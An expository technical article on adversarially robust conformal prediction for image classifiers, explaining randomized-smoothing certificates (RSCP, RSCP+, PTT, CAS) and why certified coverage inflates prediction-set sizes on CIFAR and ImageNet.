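# The set-size cost of adversarially robust conformal prediction, and the role of adversarial training

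## Prediction sets, their size, and adversarial inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that adds a margin of error to a predictive model's output. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, the margin is a prediction set, a group of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, usually 90%. The technique works with any model, accurate or not, and needs very few assumptions about the data. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace its mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. They credit split conformal prediction, the computationally light version that most people now use, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

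The 90% guarantee requires that the inputs the model receives in use come from the same source as the inputs used to set the margin. An adversary who alters inputs to fool the model violates this requirement. Since 2022, researchers have published methods that preserve the 90% figure under such alterations, but the prediction sets are larger, sometimes including every class. How much larger depends on the kind of guarantee wanted and on how the classifier was trained.

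### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The procedure needs calibration data, n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the target coverage is 1 − α.

1. Train a classifier on one part of the data, and set the calibration examples aside.
2. Choose a non-conformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits input x less well according to the model.
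3. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example, sort the n scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every possible label and keep each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) state in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that, for n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples and no ties, coverage is between 90% and 91%.

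The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it falls in the first 90 with probability 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible model.

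The coverage probability is an average over both the new input and the draw of the calibration data, so the coverage for any one calibration set may be above or below the target. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 88% to 92%, so a published coverage of 89% is no sign of failure. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the same target makes the threshold infinite, and every prediction set contains every label.

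### Two scores and an example

Almost all the work on adversarial inputs uses one of two scores. HPS is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label:

HPS(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

One way to form a prediction set is to keep every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proved that this rule gives the smallest average set size at a given coverage, provided the probabilities are the true ones.

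APS, short for adaptive prediction sets, adds up probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, introduced it with a random element, so that in the form most later papers use the score is

APS(x, y) = (sum of the probabilities of all labels more likely than y) + u · p(y | x)

with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Setting u to 1 gives the plain cumulative sum, which is easier to follow by hand.

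In this example, a model with five classes classifies a photograph of a cat. All the numbers below are invented. The right half of the table shows the model's output after an adversary has slightly altered the picture.

| Label | Probability | HPS | APS (u = 1) | Probability, altered | HPS, altered | APS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
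| dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| fox | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| rabbit | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Suppose calibration on ordinary photographs gave a threshold of 0.82 for HPS and 0.93 for APS, since each score needs its own. On the original picture, HPS gives {cat, dog} and APS gives {cat, dog, fox}. On the altered picture, HPS gives {fox, dog} and APS gives {fox, dog, wolf}, so both sets miss the cat. Getting the cat back into the HPS set would require raising the threshold to 0.95, which would give the altered picture a set of four labels. The original picture's set would also grow, from two labels to four, because the same threshold applies to every input.

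### Why coverage alone does not measure quality

A procedure that always returns every label has perfect coverage but is useless. One that returns every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise meets a 90% target exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even if the scores are pure noise, conformal prediction still reaches its target coverage by returning a large enough random selection of labels. With 100 classes and a 90% target, that means about 90 labels per set.

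The usual measure is therefore set size, the average number of labels in the prediction set. Set sizes are only comparable at equal coverage, because any method can shrink its sets by missing the true label more often. Of two methods with equal coverage, the one with smaller sets is more efficient. Published tables do not always compare methods at equal coverage, and a difference of two percentage points can account for part of an apparent gain in efficiency.

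Average set size does not show how set size varies across inputs. A good procedure gives small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs, a property called adaptivity. Angelopoulos and Bates call it "non-negotiable in practical deployments", although the coverage theorem does not imply it. HPS adapts poorly. Suppose the five label probabilities for a blurred picture are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With its threshold of 0.82, HPS includes three labels with a total probability of 0.75, while APS, with its threshold of 0.93, includes four with a total of 0.90. If those probabilities are right, HPS covers such pictures only 75% of the time and compensates by covering easy ones more often. Romano and colleagues designed APS to fix this problem, but its sets are somewhat larger in many settings.

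The natural way to make adaptivity precise is to require conditional coverage, meaning 90% for each individual input instead of 90% on average, but this requirement has two problems. Sadinle and colleagues cite an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman that, for continuous inputs, a procedure that achieves conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return all the labels. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) raises the second problem. When images leave almost no doubt about their label, a perfect model that met the requirement exactly would return the correct label 90% of the time and an undesirable empty set the other 10%. The paper instead proposes grouping inputs by the size of their sets and checking coverage within each group. If the one-label sets are right only 70% of the time, they are overconfident, whatever the average coverage.

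### Adversarial inputs and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model err. The literature uses two norms to measure the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation radius, usually written ε, is the limit on the chosen norm.

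The choice of norm and radius matters a great deal when comparing papers. The common ℓ∞ radius for images is 8/255, which lets the adversary move each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values, so moving all of them by the full amount produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that the first papers on robust conformal prediction used an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 on CIFAR images, whereas 0.5 is usual in research on defences. A change of length 0.125, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about half a step. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore allows changes with a much greater ℓ2 length than either of these radii, but an ℓ2 radius of 0.5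 lets the adversary move a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

To find a damaging change, an attacker with access to the model follows the gradient of its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted region:

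x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and Π returns a point to the region within ε of the original input. Liu and colleagues use 100 steps of size 2/255 for most of their tests. For their headline comparisons they use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that need no manual tuning, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. PGD in its usual form and AutoAttack both try to change the top-ranked label, not to enlarge prediction sets, so set sizes measured under them don't show how large the sets would be under an attack designed to enlarge them.

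Adversarial training is the standard defence. Madry and colleagues cast it as a contest between two optimisers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation looks for the change δ to each training example that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice one runs a few steps of PGD on each batch (Liu and colleagues use ten) and then updates the model on the altered batch.

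Two variants of adversarial training recur in the experiments on set size. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, trains on the ordinary loss for unaltered inputs plus a penalty for any gap between the model's predictions on an input and on its altered copy. MART, by Wang and colleagues, also penalises that gap, but more heavily when the model gives the true label a low probability. Both tend to raise robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs whose top label is still correct, but higher robust accuracy does not necessarily mean smaller sets.

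### Three ways to calibrate, and what each guarantees

Papers on "robust" conformal prediction report coverage figures that look alike and mean different things, because the calibration step can follow three different recipes.

Standard conformal prediction calibrates on clean data. Its 90% coverage guarantee doesn't extend to adversarially altered test inputs, because they are no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration examples. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated a standard CIFAR-10 classifier to 90% coverage and saw coverage fall to about 30% on attacked images. They also showed that a bound on how much a perturbation can raise the score gives a lower bound on coverage under attack. However, the user learns this lower bound only after calibrating and cannot choose it.

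Calibration on attacked data means running a known attack on the calibration examples before computing the threshold. If the test inputs go through the same attack, at the same radius and against the same model, calibration and test examples are exchangeable again and the usual proof applies. The resulting 90% coverage guarantee holds only for that attack. An adversary who later switches to a stronger one can push coverage below the target, and the sets for clean inputs are generally larger than necessary.

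For small perturbations, Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, approximate the range of test-time attack strengths over which such a threshold keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance, such as 87% to 93%. Coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts the range upwards without widening it; its width depends on the tolerance and on how sharply the model's output reacts to changes in the input. This is useful for planning, but it is a first-order approximation that assumes smooth models, and the experiments use the one-step FGSM attack. It gives no protection against a different kind of adversary.

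Certified robust coverage is the strongest of the three. It requires

P[ Y ∈ C(x̃) ] ≥ 1 − α for every x̃ within distance ε of the clean input x

whatever method produced x̃. The calibration data stay clean. The method instead needs a proven limit on how much any permitted change can raise a label's score, and it loosens the threshold by that amount. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, set out the chain of reasoning in one line: if the clean input's true label was under the old threshold, the altered input's true label must be under the new one. Nothing in that chain depends on what the attacker knows, so it covers someone who has the model, the calibration data and the threshold in hand. It does depend on the norm and the radius. A certificate for ℓ2 changes of length 0.125 gives no assurance against the ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 that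 Liu and colleagues run, and the 90% is still an average over inputs.

The theorem of Gendler and colleagues starts from clean calibration data and holds for any attack within the radius. Liu and colleagues instead attack both calibration and test examples with the same adversary, but they describe this as the setting of Gendler and colleagues and list the known attack as a limitation of both papers. The difference affects set size because a certificate must allow for every permitted change, including changes that no existing attack would find, so it needs a higher threshold.

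## Why certifying coverage makes the sets larger

For an ordinary deep network, nobody knows a useful limit on how far a permitted change can raise a label's score, because a change too small to see can take the true label's score from the bottom of its range to the top. Gendler and colleagues solved this with randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which averages the score over many noisy copies of the input. This average moves slowly as the input changes, and the most a permitted change can move it determines how much RSCP raises the threshold.

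### The smoothed score and the raised threshold

Let S(x, y) be any non-conformity score between 0 and 1, such as HPS or APS. RSCP adds Gaussian noise v, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input. It takes the expected score over the noise and converts the result to the scale of the normal distribution:

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( E[ S(x + v, y) ] )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. On this scale the adversary's power has a simple form. If x̃ lies within ℓ2 distance ε of x, then for every label

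S̃(x̃, y) ≤ S̃(x, y) + ε/σ

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the input. Altering the input moves the centre by at most ε, and if ε is small next to σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely. The worst possible score function is a step, equal to 0 on one side of a plane and 1 on the other, with the plane perpendicular to the adversary's move. If the centre lies a signed distance d inside the side where the score is 1, the average score is Φ(d/σ). Moving the centre ε further into that side raises the average to Φ((d + ε)/σ), a rise of exactly ε/σ on the S̃ scale. No other score between 0 and 1 can rise faster on that scale, so the ε/σ limit holds for any network.

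RSCP calibrates the threshold τ for the smoothed scores on clean examples, as usual, and then keeps every label with S̃(x̃, y) ≤ τ + ε/σ.

The usual settings for CIFAR images are ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, which give a shift of 0.5. On the original 0-to-1 scale, this shift raises a threshold of 0.50 to 0.69 and one of 0.82 to 0.92. If the HPS values in the earlier cat example were averages over noise, the fox, at 0.88, would now join the cat and the dog in the set. In return, no permitted change could raise the cat's score from 0.45 past 0.65, so the jump to 0.95 in that example could not happen.

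The raised threshold also applies to clean images. When Gendler and colleagues ran RSCP on clean test images, coverage exceeded the 90% target, and the sets were about as large as under attack.

### What the shift costs

Raising the threshold has the same effect as asking for more coverage. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose true label has a smoothed score of at most t. Calibration picks τ so that F(τ) = 1 − α, and the raised threshold covers F(τ + ε/σ) of clean inputs. Yan and colleagues approximate the difference with a straight line:

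excess coverage = F(τ + ε/σ) − F(τ) ≈ F′(τ) · ε/σ

The slope F′(τ) is the density of the true labels' scores at the threshold. If F is steep there, a small shift in the threshold includes many more true labels, and a user who asked for 90% coverage gets sets as large as a target of, for example, 95% would produce. The extra coverage tends to add many labels to the sets because it comes from the hardest inputs, where many wrong labels score better than the true one. If the user smooths the score but leaves the threshold alone, coverage under attack can fall to F(τ − ε/σ). A steep F therefore means both a larger possible loss of coverage and a larger increase in set size to prevent it.

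Yan and colleagues checked the approximation on a toy problem that can be solved exactly. The input is a number between −0.5 and 0.5, the label is its sign, and the model's probability for the positive label rises linearly from 0 to 1. They kept the target at 90% and ε fixed at 0.01, and tried three values of σ. The slope at the threshold is about 0.79 for all three, so the shift explains the differences in the results.

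| σ | Shift ε/σ | Slope × shift | Actual excess coverage | Average set size (two labels) | Labels added by the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 points | 8.0 points | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.032 | 0.32 | 25 points | 10 points | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 79 points | 10 points | 1.62 | 0.72 |

(An average below one label means that some of the sets are empty.)

For the smallest shift the approximation is almost exact. For the other two it overshoots, since coverage can't exceed 100%. Sets can keep growing after coverage reaches that limit, because once the threshold has passed the score of every true label, each further label it admits is wrong. The product of slope and shift is therefore still a fair guide to the number of added labels, even where it is a poor estimate of coverage. This also suggests that reshaping the score to make F flatter near the threshold would limit the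 growth, and some of the methods that shrink certified sets do this.

On real images, raising the threshold enlarges the sets only moderately. With HPS on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues measured an average of 1.48 labels with the smoothed score and the ordinary threshold, and 2.11 with the raised threshold. The increase also seems larger than known attacks require. Gendler and colleagues attacked the smoothed score with SmoothAdv, a version of PGD built for smoothed classifiers, without raising the threshold. Coverage with HPS was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and 88.1% on ImageNet (1,000 classes), against 27% to 38% for unsmoothed scores under PGD. Smoothing therefore prevented most of the loss, and the attack lowered coverage by only two or three points. With the raised threshold, coverage under SmoothAdv was 93.4% to 94.1% in Yan and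 colleagues' runs. A better attack might remove some of this extra coverage, as Gendler and colleagues acknowledge, but part of it comes from guarding against a step-shaped score that a real network need not have.

### The error that RSCP left out

The expected score over all possible noise cannot be computed exactly, so RSCP averages the score over N noisy copies of the input (256 in the CIFAR experiments) and treats this estimate as the true average. But the ε/σ inequality holds only for the true average. Two estimates can differ by more than ε/σ because of chance in the noise draws, and then the proof fails. Gendler and colleagues suggested bounding this error in future work. Yan and colleagues argue that without such a bound the certificate is invalid in practice, although they grant that the method works well empirically.

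One repair is to bound the error of every score that enters the calculation. Because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set, all of these bounds must hold at once. If each of 10,000 calibration scores independently stays within its error bound with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them do is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Requiring far more confidence in each bound raises this probability but makes the bounds wider.

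Yan and colleagues' correction, RSCP+, avoids most of the bounds by using the estimate itself as the score. The calibration scores and the clean test score are then all averages over N random copies, computed in the same way, so they are exchangeable and the ordinary conformal argument applies to them as they stand. What remains is to connect the estimate for the clean test input, which nobody sees, with the estimate for the altered one. That takes three steps:

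1. The true average for the clean input is at most its estimate plus b.
2. The true average for the altered input exceeds the one for the clean input by at most ε/σ on the normal scale.
3. The estimate for the altered input is at most its true average plus b.

The margin b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent draws between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. The chance of straying by b or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2Nb²). Setting that chance equal to β and solving for b gives

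b = √( −ln β / (2N) )

Steps 1 and 3 each fail with probability at most β, so RSCP+ calibrates at 1 − α + 2β to compensate. With τ now standing for the calibrated threshold on the 0-to-1 scale, it keeps label y when

Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ )

where Ŝ is the estimate. The margin enters twice, once raising the threshold and once lowering the score of every candidate label. Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, blame this double adjustment for the fact that RSCP+ often returns every label.

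### When every label gets in

The numbers show how quickly that happens. Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and N = 256, so the calibration target is 90.2%. A score is at most 1, so no label can stay out once the right-hand side of the rule reaches 1 − b. Working back from there gives the calibrated threshold at which every label enters:

| Step | N = 256 | N = 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| b = √(6.908 / 2N) | √(6.908 / 512) = 0.116 | √(6.908 / 8192) = 0.029 |
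| Right-hand side that admits everything, 1 − b | 0.884 | 0.971 |
| On the normal scale, Φ⁻¹(1 − b) | 1.194 | 1.895 |
| Minus the shift of 0.5 | 0.694 | 1.395 |
| Back to the 0-to-1 scale | 0.756 | 0.919 |
| Minus b | **0.64** | **0.89** |

With HPS, a calibrated threshold of 0.64 means that the true label's probability, averaged over the noisy copies, is at least 0.36 on about nine in ten clean images. That is a high average for networks classifying noisy images. With 4,096 copies, this lower bound is only 0.11.

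The sets grow even below the limit. The next table gives the highest score at which a label still enters the set, for three calibrated thresholds and the same shift of 0.5. The column for exact averages shows the effect of the shift alone.

| Calibrated threshold | Exact average | N = 4096 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | every label |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | every label | every label |

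Without an adversary, the limit at N = 256 would still be 1 − 2b, or 0.77, so the sampling margin lowers the limit more than the adversary does. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many passes through the network for every input. Gendler and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction took 0.019 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. RSCP with 256 copies took 0.031 seconds when the GPU processed the copies in one batch and 4.9 seconds when it processed them one at a time.

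Yan and colleagues then ran RSCP+ with HPS and APS exactly as Gendler and colleagues had used them. The prediction sets contained every label on all three data sets.

| Data set | Radius ε | σ | RSCP, HPS | RSCP, APS | RSCP+, either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.11 | 2.75 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 14.30 | 16.19 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.5 | 16.64 | 51.72 | 1,000 |

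RSCP and RSCP+ use the same base scores and the same shift of 0.5, so the sampling correction accounts for the jump in set size between them. Neither the shift nor b depends on the number of classes, and the limit of 0.64 is the same in all three rows. On CIFAR-10 the sets also stayed at 10 labels when Yan and colleagues varied σ from 0.125 to 1 and when they raised the radius to 0.5, even though they used a somewhat tighter error bound in those runs. Adding 500 calibration images made no difference on any of the three data sets.

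It is unclear how much of this correction is necessary. Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the scores except their range. The average of 256 draws between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.031, so a margin of 0.116 is nearly four standard errors even for the most spread-out scores possible. Gendler and colleagues found that using more than 256 copies, or even more than 64, barely changed coverage or set size, which suggests that the actual sampling errors are small. But an experiment with one attack does not prove coverage, so the certificate still requires some bound. A bound better suited to the data would enlarge the sets less, and several of the later gains come from using such bounds.

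Other smoothing methods have run into the same problem. CAS (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses more information about the distribution of noisy scores to get a smaller shift. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) tested CAS on ImageNet at 90% coverage with 2,000 noisy copies per image. It returned all 1,000 labels with the sampling correction, but without the correction its sets were about as small as those of their newer method. The number of classes does matter here, because the correction in CAS divides the permitted chance of failure among all calibration examples and all candidate labels, so each label's bound must be wider.

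### A model that has to see through noise

The shift and the sampling margin both act on a threshold the model has already determined, while smoothing makes the classification itself harder. Noise with σ = 0.25 added to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14. To certify against a change of length 0.125, the network has to classify images that the noise has altered by roughly a hundred times as much.

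A network trained only on clean images handles noisy ones badly. Gendler and colleagues applied RSCP to such a network on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and radius 0.125. Their sets averaged 9 of the 10 labels, even though the shift was only 0.25 and they made no sampling correction. Yan and colleagues report an average of 2.57 labels at the same σ and radius, using HPS and a network trained on noisy images.

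Training on noise helps, but it lowers accuracy. The table lists Gendler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained and tested with noise of strength σ, alongside the set sizes Yan and colleagues measured for RSCP with HPS. Neither set-size column includes the sampling correction.

| σ | Accuracy under noise, no attack | Set size at radius 0.125 (shift) | Set size at radius σ/2 (shift 0.5) |
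|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 81.7% | 2.00 (1) | not reported |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 2.11 (0.5) | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 2.57 (0.25) | 3.30 |
| 1 | 48.0% | 3.78 (0.125) | 5.76 |

In the third column, the shift falls to an eighth of its first value, but the sets still grow because the model gets worse faster than the shift shrinks. In the last column, the shift stays at 0.5 and set size nearly triples. Most of that growth must come from the weaker network, though the attack on the test images also gets stronger as the radius grows. In the bottom row, the network stays the same, and increasing the radius from 0.125 to 0.5 adds about two labels.

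This trade-off limits how much a user can shrink the sets by tuning σ. Gendler and colleagues recommend σ = 2ε, which worked on all three data sets, and on CIFAR-100 the sets were smallest at about that value. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, σ = ε did slightly better, so the best value depends on the data and the model.

On CIFAR-10 with HPS, radius ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a standard network with 89.9% accuracy on clean images needs sets of about one label for 90% coverage. Switching to a noise-trained network and a smoothed score brings the average set size to 1.48, raising the threshold by ε/σ brings it to 2.11, and allowing for sampling error with 256 noisy copies brings it to 10. Adding the steps in this order exaggerates the last one, because the effects compound. A network that gave the true label a higher probability under noise would have a lower calibrated threshold. From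 a threshold of 0.50, the same shift and margin would lead to a cut-off of 0.90, which still excludes labels with very low predicted probability. Robust conformal training, which builds the smoothing and the raised threshold into the training loss, is meant to produce such a network.

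## Smaller certified sets from the same model

Only training can make a network better at classifying noisy images, but the shift and the sampling margin depend on which score the method averages over the noise and which inequality bounds the error of that average. A user can change the score or the inequality without retraining the network. Four methods published since 2024 do this, and on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 0.125, they reduce the certified sets from all ten labels to between two and three.

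### Reshaping the score before the noise

The shift admits many labels when many true labels score close to the threshold. Yan and colleagues thin out that region with post-training transformation (PTT), which changes the base score before RSCP+ averages it over noise. PTT needs 500 extra labelled examples, separate from the training and calibration data, and has two steps:

1. Replace each score by its rank, meaning the share of the 500 held-out true-label scores that lie below it. True-label scores then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution was before.
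2. Pass the rank q through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − b)/T)), with b = 0.9 and T = 1/400.

With these settings, a rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.5, and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98. Nearly every score ends up close to 0 or 1, and the density of true-label scores at the threshold falls from 1 to 4T, or 0.01. After averaging, a label's score is roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label fits worse than 90% of the held-out true labels.

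PTT has to come before the averaging, because stretching the scale afterward would stretch the shift by the same factor. Applying it first keeps the certificate valid, since the ε/σ limit holds for any base score between 0 and 1. Both steps of PTT also keep the scores in order, so PTT does not change the sets from ordinary conformal prediction and helps only the smoothed version.

On the toy problem from the previous section, PTT's excess coverage tends to 2 points for all three values of σ as T goes to zero. Its average set size tends to 0.92, compared with 0.98, 1.15 and 1.62 for HPS. No certificate could do better on this problem, because each class occupies an interval of length 0.5, and an adversary who can move the input by 0.01 can move 2% of that interval across any cut-off.

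The saving is smaller on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the sampling correction, Yan and colleagues split the average set size into the labels that the smoothed score would include anyway and the labels that the raised threshold adds. PTT left the first part almost unchanged (1.48 without it, 1.47 with it) and halved the second, from 0.63 to 0.31. The table gives their results for all three data sets, at the same radii and noise levels as before.

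| Data set | Score | No sampling correction | No correction, PTT | Corrected, PTT | Corrected, PTT and Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HPS | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | APS | 2.75 | 2.20 | 2.69 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | HPS | 14.30 | 10.78 | 26.06 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | APS | 16.19 | 12.78 | 21.96 | not reported |
| ImageNet | HPS | 16.64 | 8.52 | 1,000 | 59.12 |
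| ImageNet | APS | 51.72 | 30.20 | 94.66 | 70.87 |

Only the results in the two right-hand columns are certified, and the last column uses a tighter sampling bound, explained below. The paper's headline gains, up to 4.36 times on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 times on ImageNet, come from comparing these columns with RSCP+ on the plain scores. That baseline returned every label, so any method that excludes some labels looks good against it. The uncorrected columns are a fairer measure of the transformation, and there PTT shrinks the sets by 16% to 49%.

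PTT also helps with the sampling margin, though it was not designed to. With the plain scores, the calibrated threshold is above 0.64 on all three data sets, and 0.64 is the limit at which RSCP+ with 256 copies returns every label. With the transformed scores, the threshold is usually below that limit, but sometimes only slightly, and a single unlucky calibration set can push it over.

Two of the averages in the table come from splits with widely varying set sizes. Over 50 random splits, the standard deviation is 15.5 labels on CIFAR-100 with HPS and 136 on ImageNet with HPS and the Bernstein bound. Yan and colleagues attribute the spread to splits in which the method returned the full label set. The figures are consistent with two such splits on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The remaining splits would then average about 23 labels on CIFAR-100 and 40 on ImageNet, so almost no ImageNet split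 would have an average set size near the reported 59.

PTT can also make the sets larger. Yan and colleagues constructed a score that slightly favours the wrong class outside the range of the data, and at one noise level PTT increased the average set size from 0.525 to 0.529 labels. They never saw this happen on real images.

### Cutting the sampling margin

On ImageNet with HPS, PTT alone failed completely: all 50 splits gave 1,000 labels. The fix was a better inequality. Hoeffding's margin of 0.116 takes no account of the variance of the scores, which anyone with the noisy copies in hand can measure. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses that variance, V:

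b = √( 2V · ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

With N = 256 and β = 0.001, the Bernstein margin is 0.244·√V + 0.070. If a label's score hardly varies between copies, the margin is about 0.07. If the scores split evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.19, which is larger than the Hoeffding margin. After PTT the scores are nearly all 0 or 1, so the Bernstein margin is smaller only for labels whose average score is within about 0.04 of 0 or 1. These include the clearly wrong labels, which have averages near 1 and number in the hundreds per image on ImageNet.

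The new margin applies only to the input that the user receives. The margin between the unseen clean input and its true average stays at Hoeffding's value because nobody can sample around an image they don't have. Repeating the calculation from the previous section with 0.070 on one side and 0.116 on the other raises the limit at which every label enters from 0.64 to about 0.72. For HPS on ImageNet, the calibrated threshold must therefore have been between those two values in nearly every split. This narrow range explains why one split still failed.

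Taking more noisy copies shrinks both margins at once. Yan and colleagues measured the effect with PTT and HPS:

| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (with Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | not reported | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | not reported | not reported |
| 4,096 | 1.816 | not reported | not reported |
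| No correction | 1.78 | 10.78 | 8.52 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies makes the sets about half a label smaller, leaving them 0.04 labels above the uncorrected size. On ImageNet, using four times as many copies makes the sets almost six times smaller. Sampling error was therefore the main reason for the large certified sets on ImageNet, and more compute can remove most of it.

The margin also changes which σ gives the smallest sets. At radius 0.125 on CIFAR-10, PTT without the correction gave its smallest sets at σ = 0.125, averaging 1.62 labels. With the correction and a Bernstein bound, the average at σ = 0.125 rose to 3.34 labels, and the smallest sets came at σ = 0.25, averaging 2.15. A smaller σ means a larger shift, which lowers the calibrated threshold at which the margin makes the sets include every label.

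### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

PTT chooses a score for which the worst case assumed by the ε/σ bound is close to what actually happens. Another approach keeps the score and tightens the bound. RSCP's bound uses only the average of the noisy scores, but the individual scores contain much more information.

Suppose a label's HPS is 0.4 on half of the noisy copies and 0.6 on the other half. Its average is 0.5, and with a shift of 0.5 the RSCP limit is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The average can't actually exceed 0.6, because the adversary can only change how often each of the two values occurs. Whether a copy scores 0.6 is a yes-or-no question, so the step-function argument behind the ε/σ limit applies to the frequency of 0.6, which can rise from 50% to 69%. The average can then reach 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.69 × 0.6, or 0.54.

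This is the idea behind CAS, short for CDF-aware sets, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, built on a bound that Kumar and colleagues had derived for certifying a classifier's confidence. CAS divides the range from 0 to 1 at cut points b₁ = 0 < b₂ < … < bₘ = 1, records the share pⱼ of noisy copies with a score of at most bⱼ, and limits the average score under attack to

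1 − Σ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − ε/σ ) · (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ), summed over j = 2, …, m − 1

CAS therefore removes the inflation caused by an overly pessimistic shift. How much this helps depends on the scores. If the noisy scores are all 0 or 1, the two limits are equal and CAS gains nothing.

CAS can also compute its bounds at calibration time instead of test time. Computing them at test time means bounding the score of every label for every new input, which on ImageNet takes 1,000 bounds per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead bound how bad the true label's score could become for each calibration example, set the threshold from those pessimistic scores, and compare new inputs' scores with it directly. On CIFAR-10, this version also gave smaller sets.

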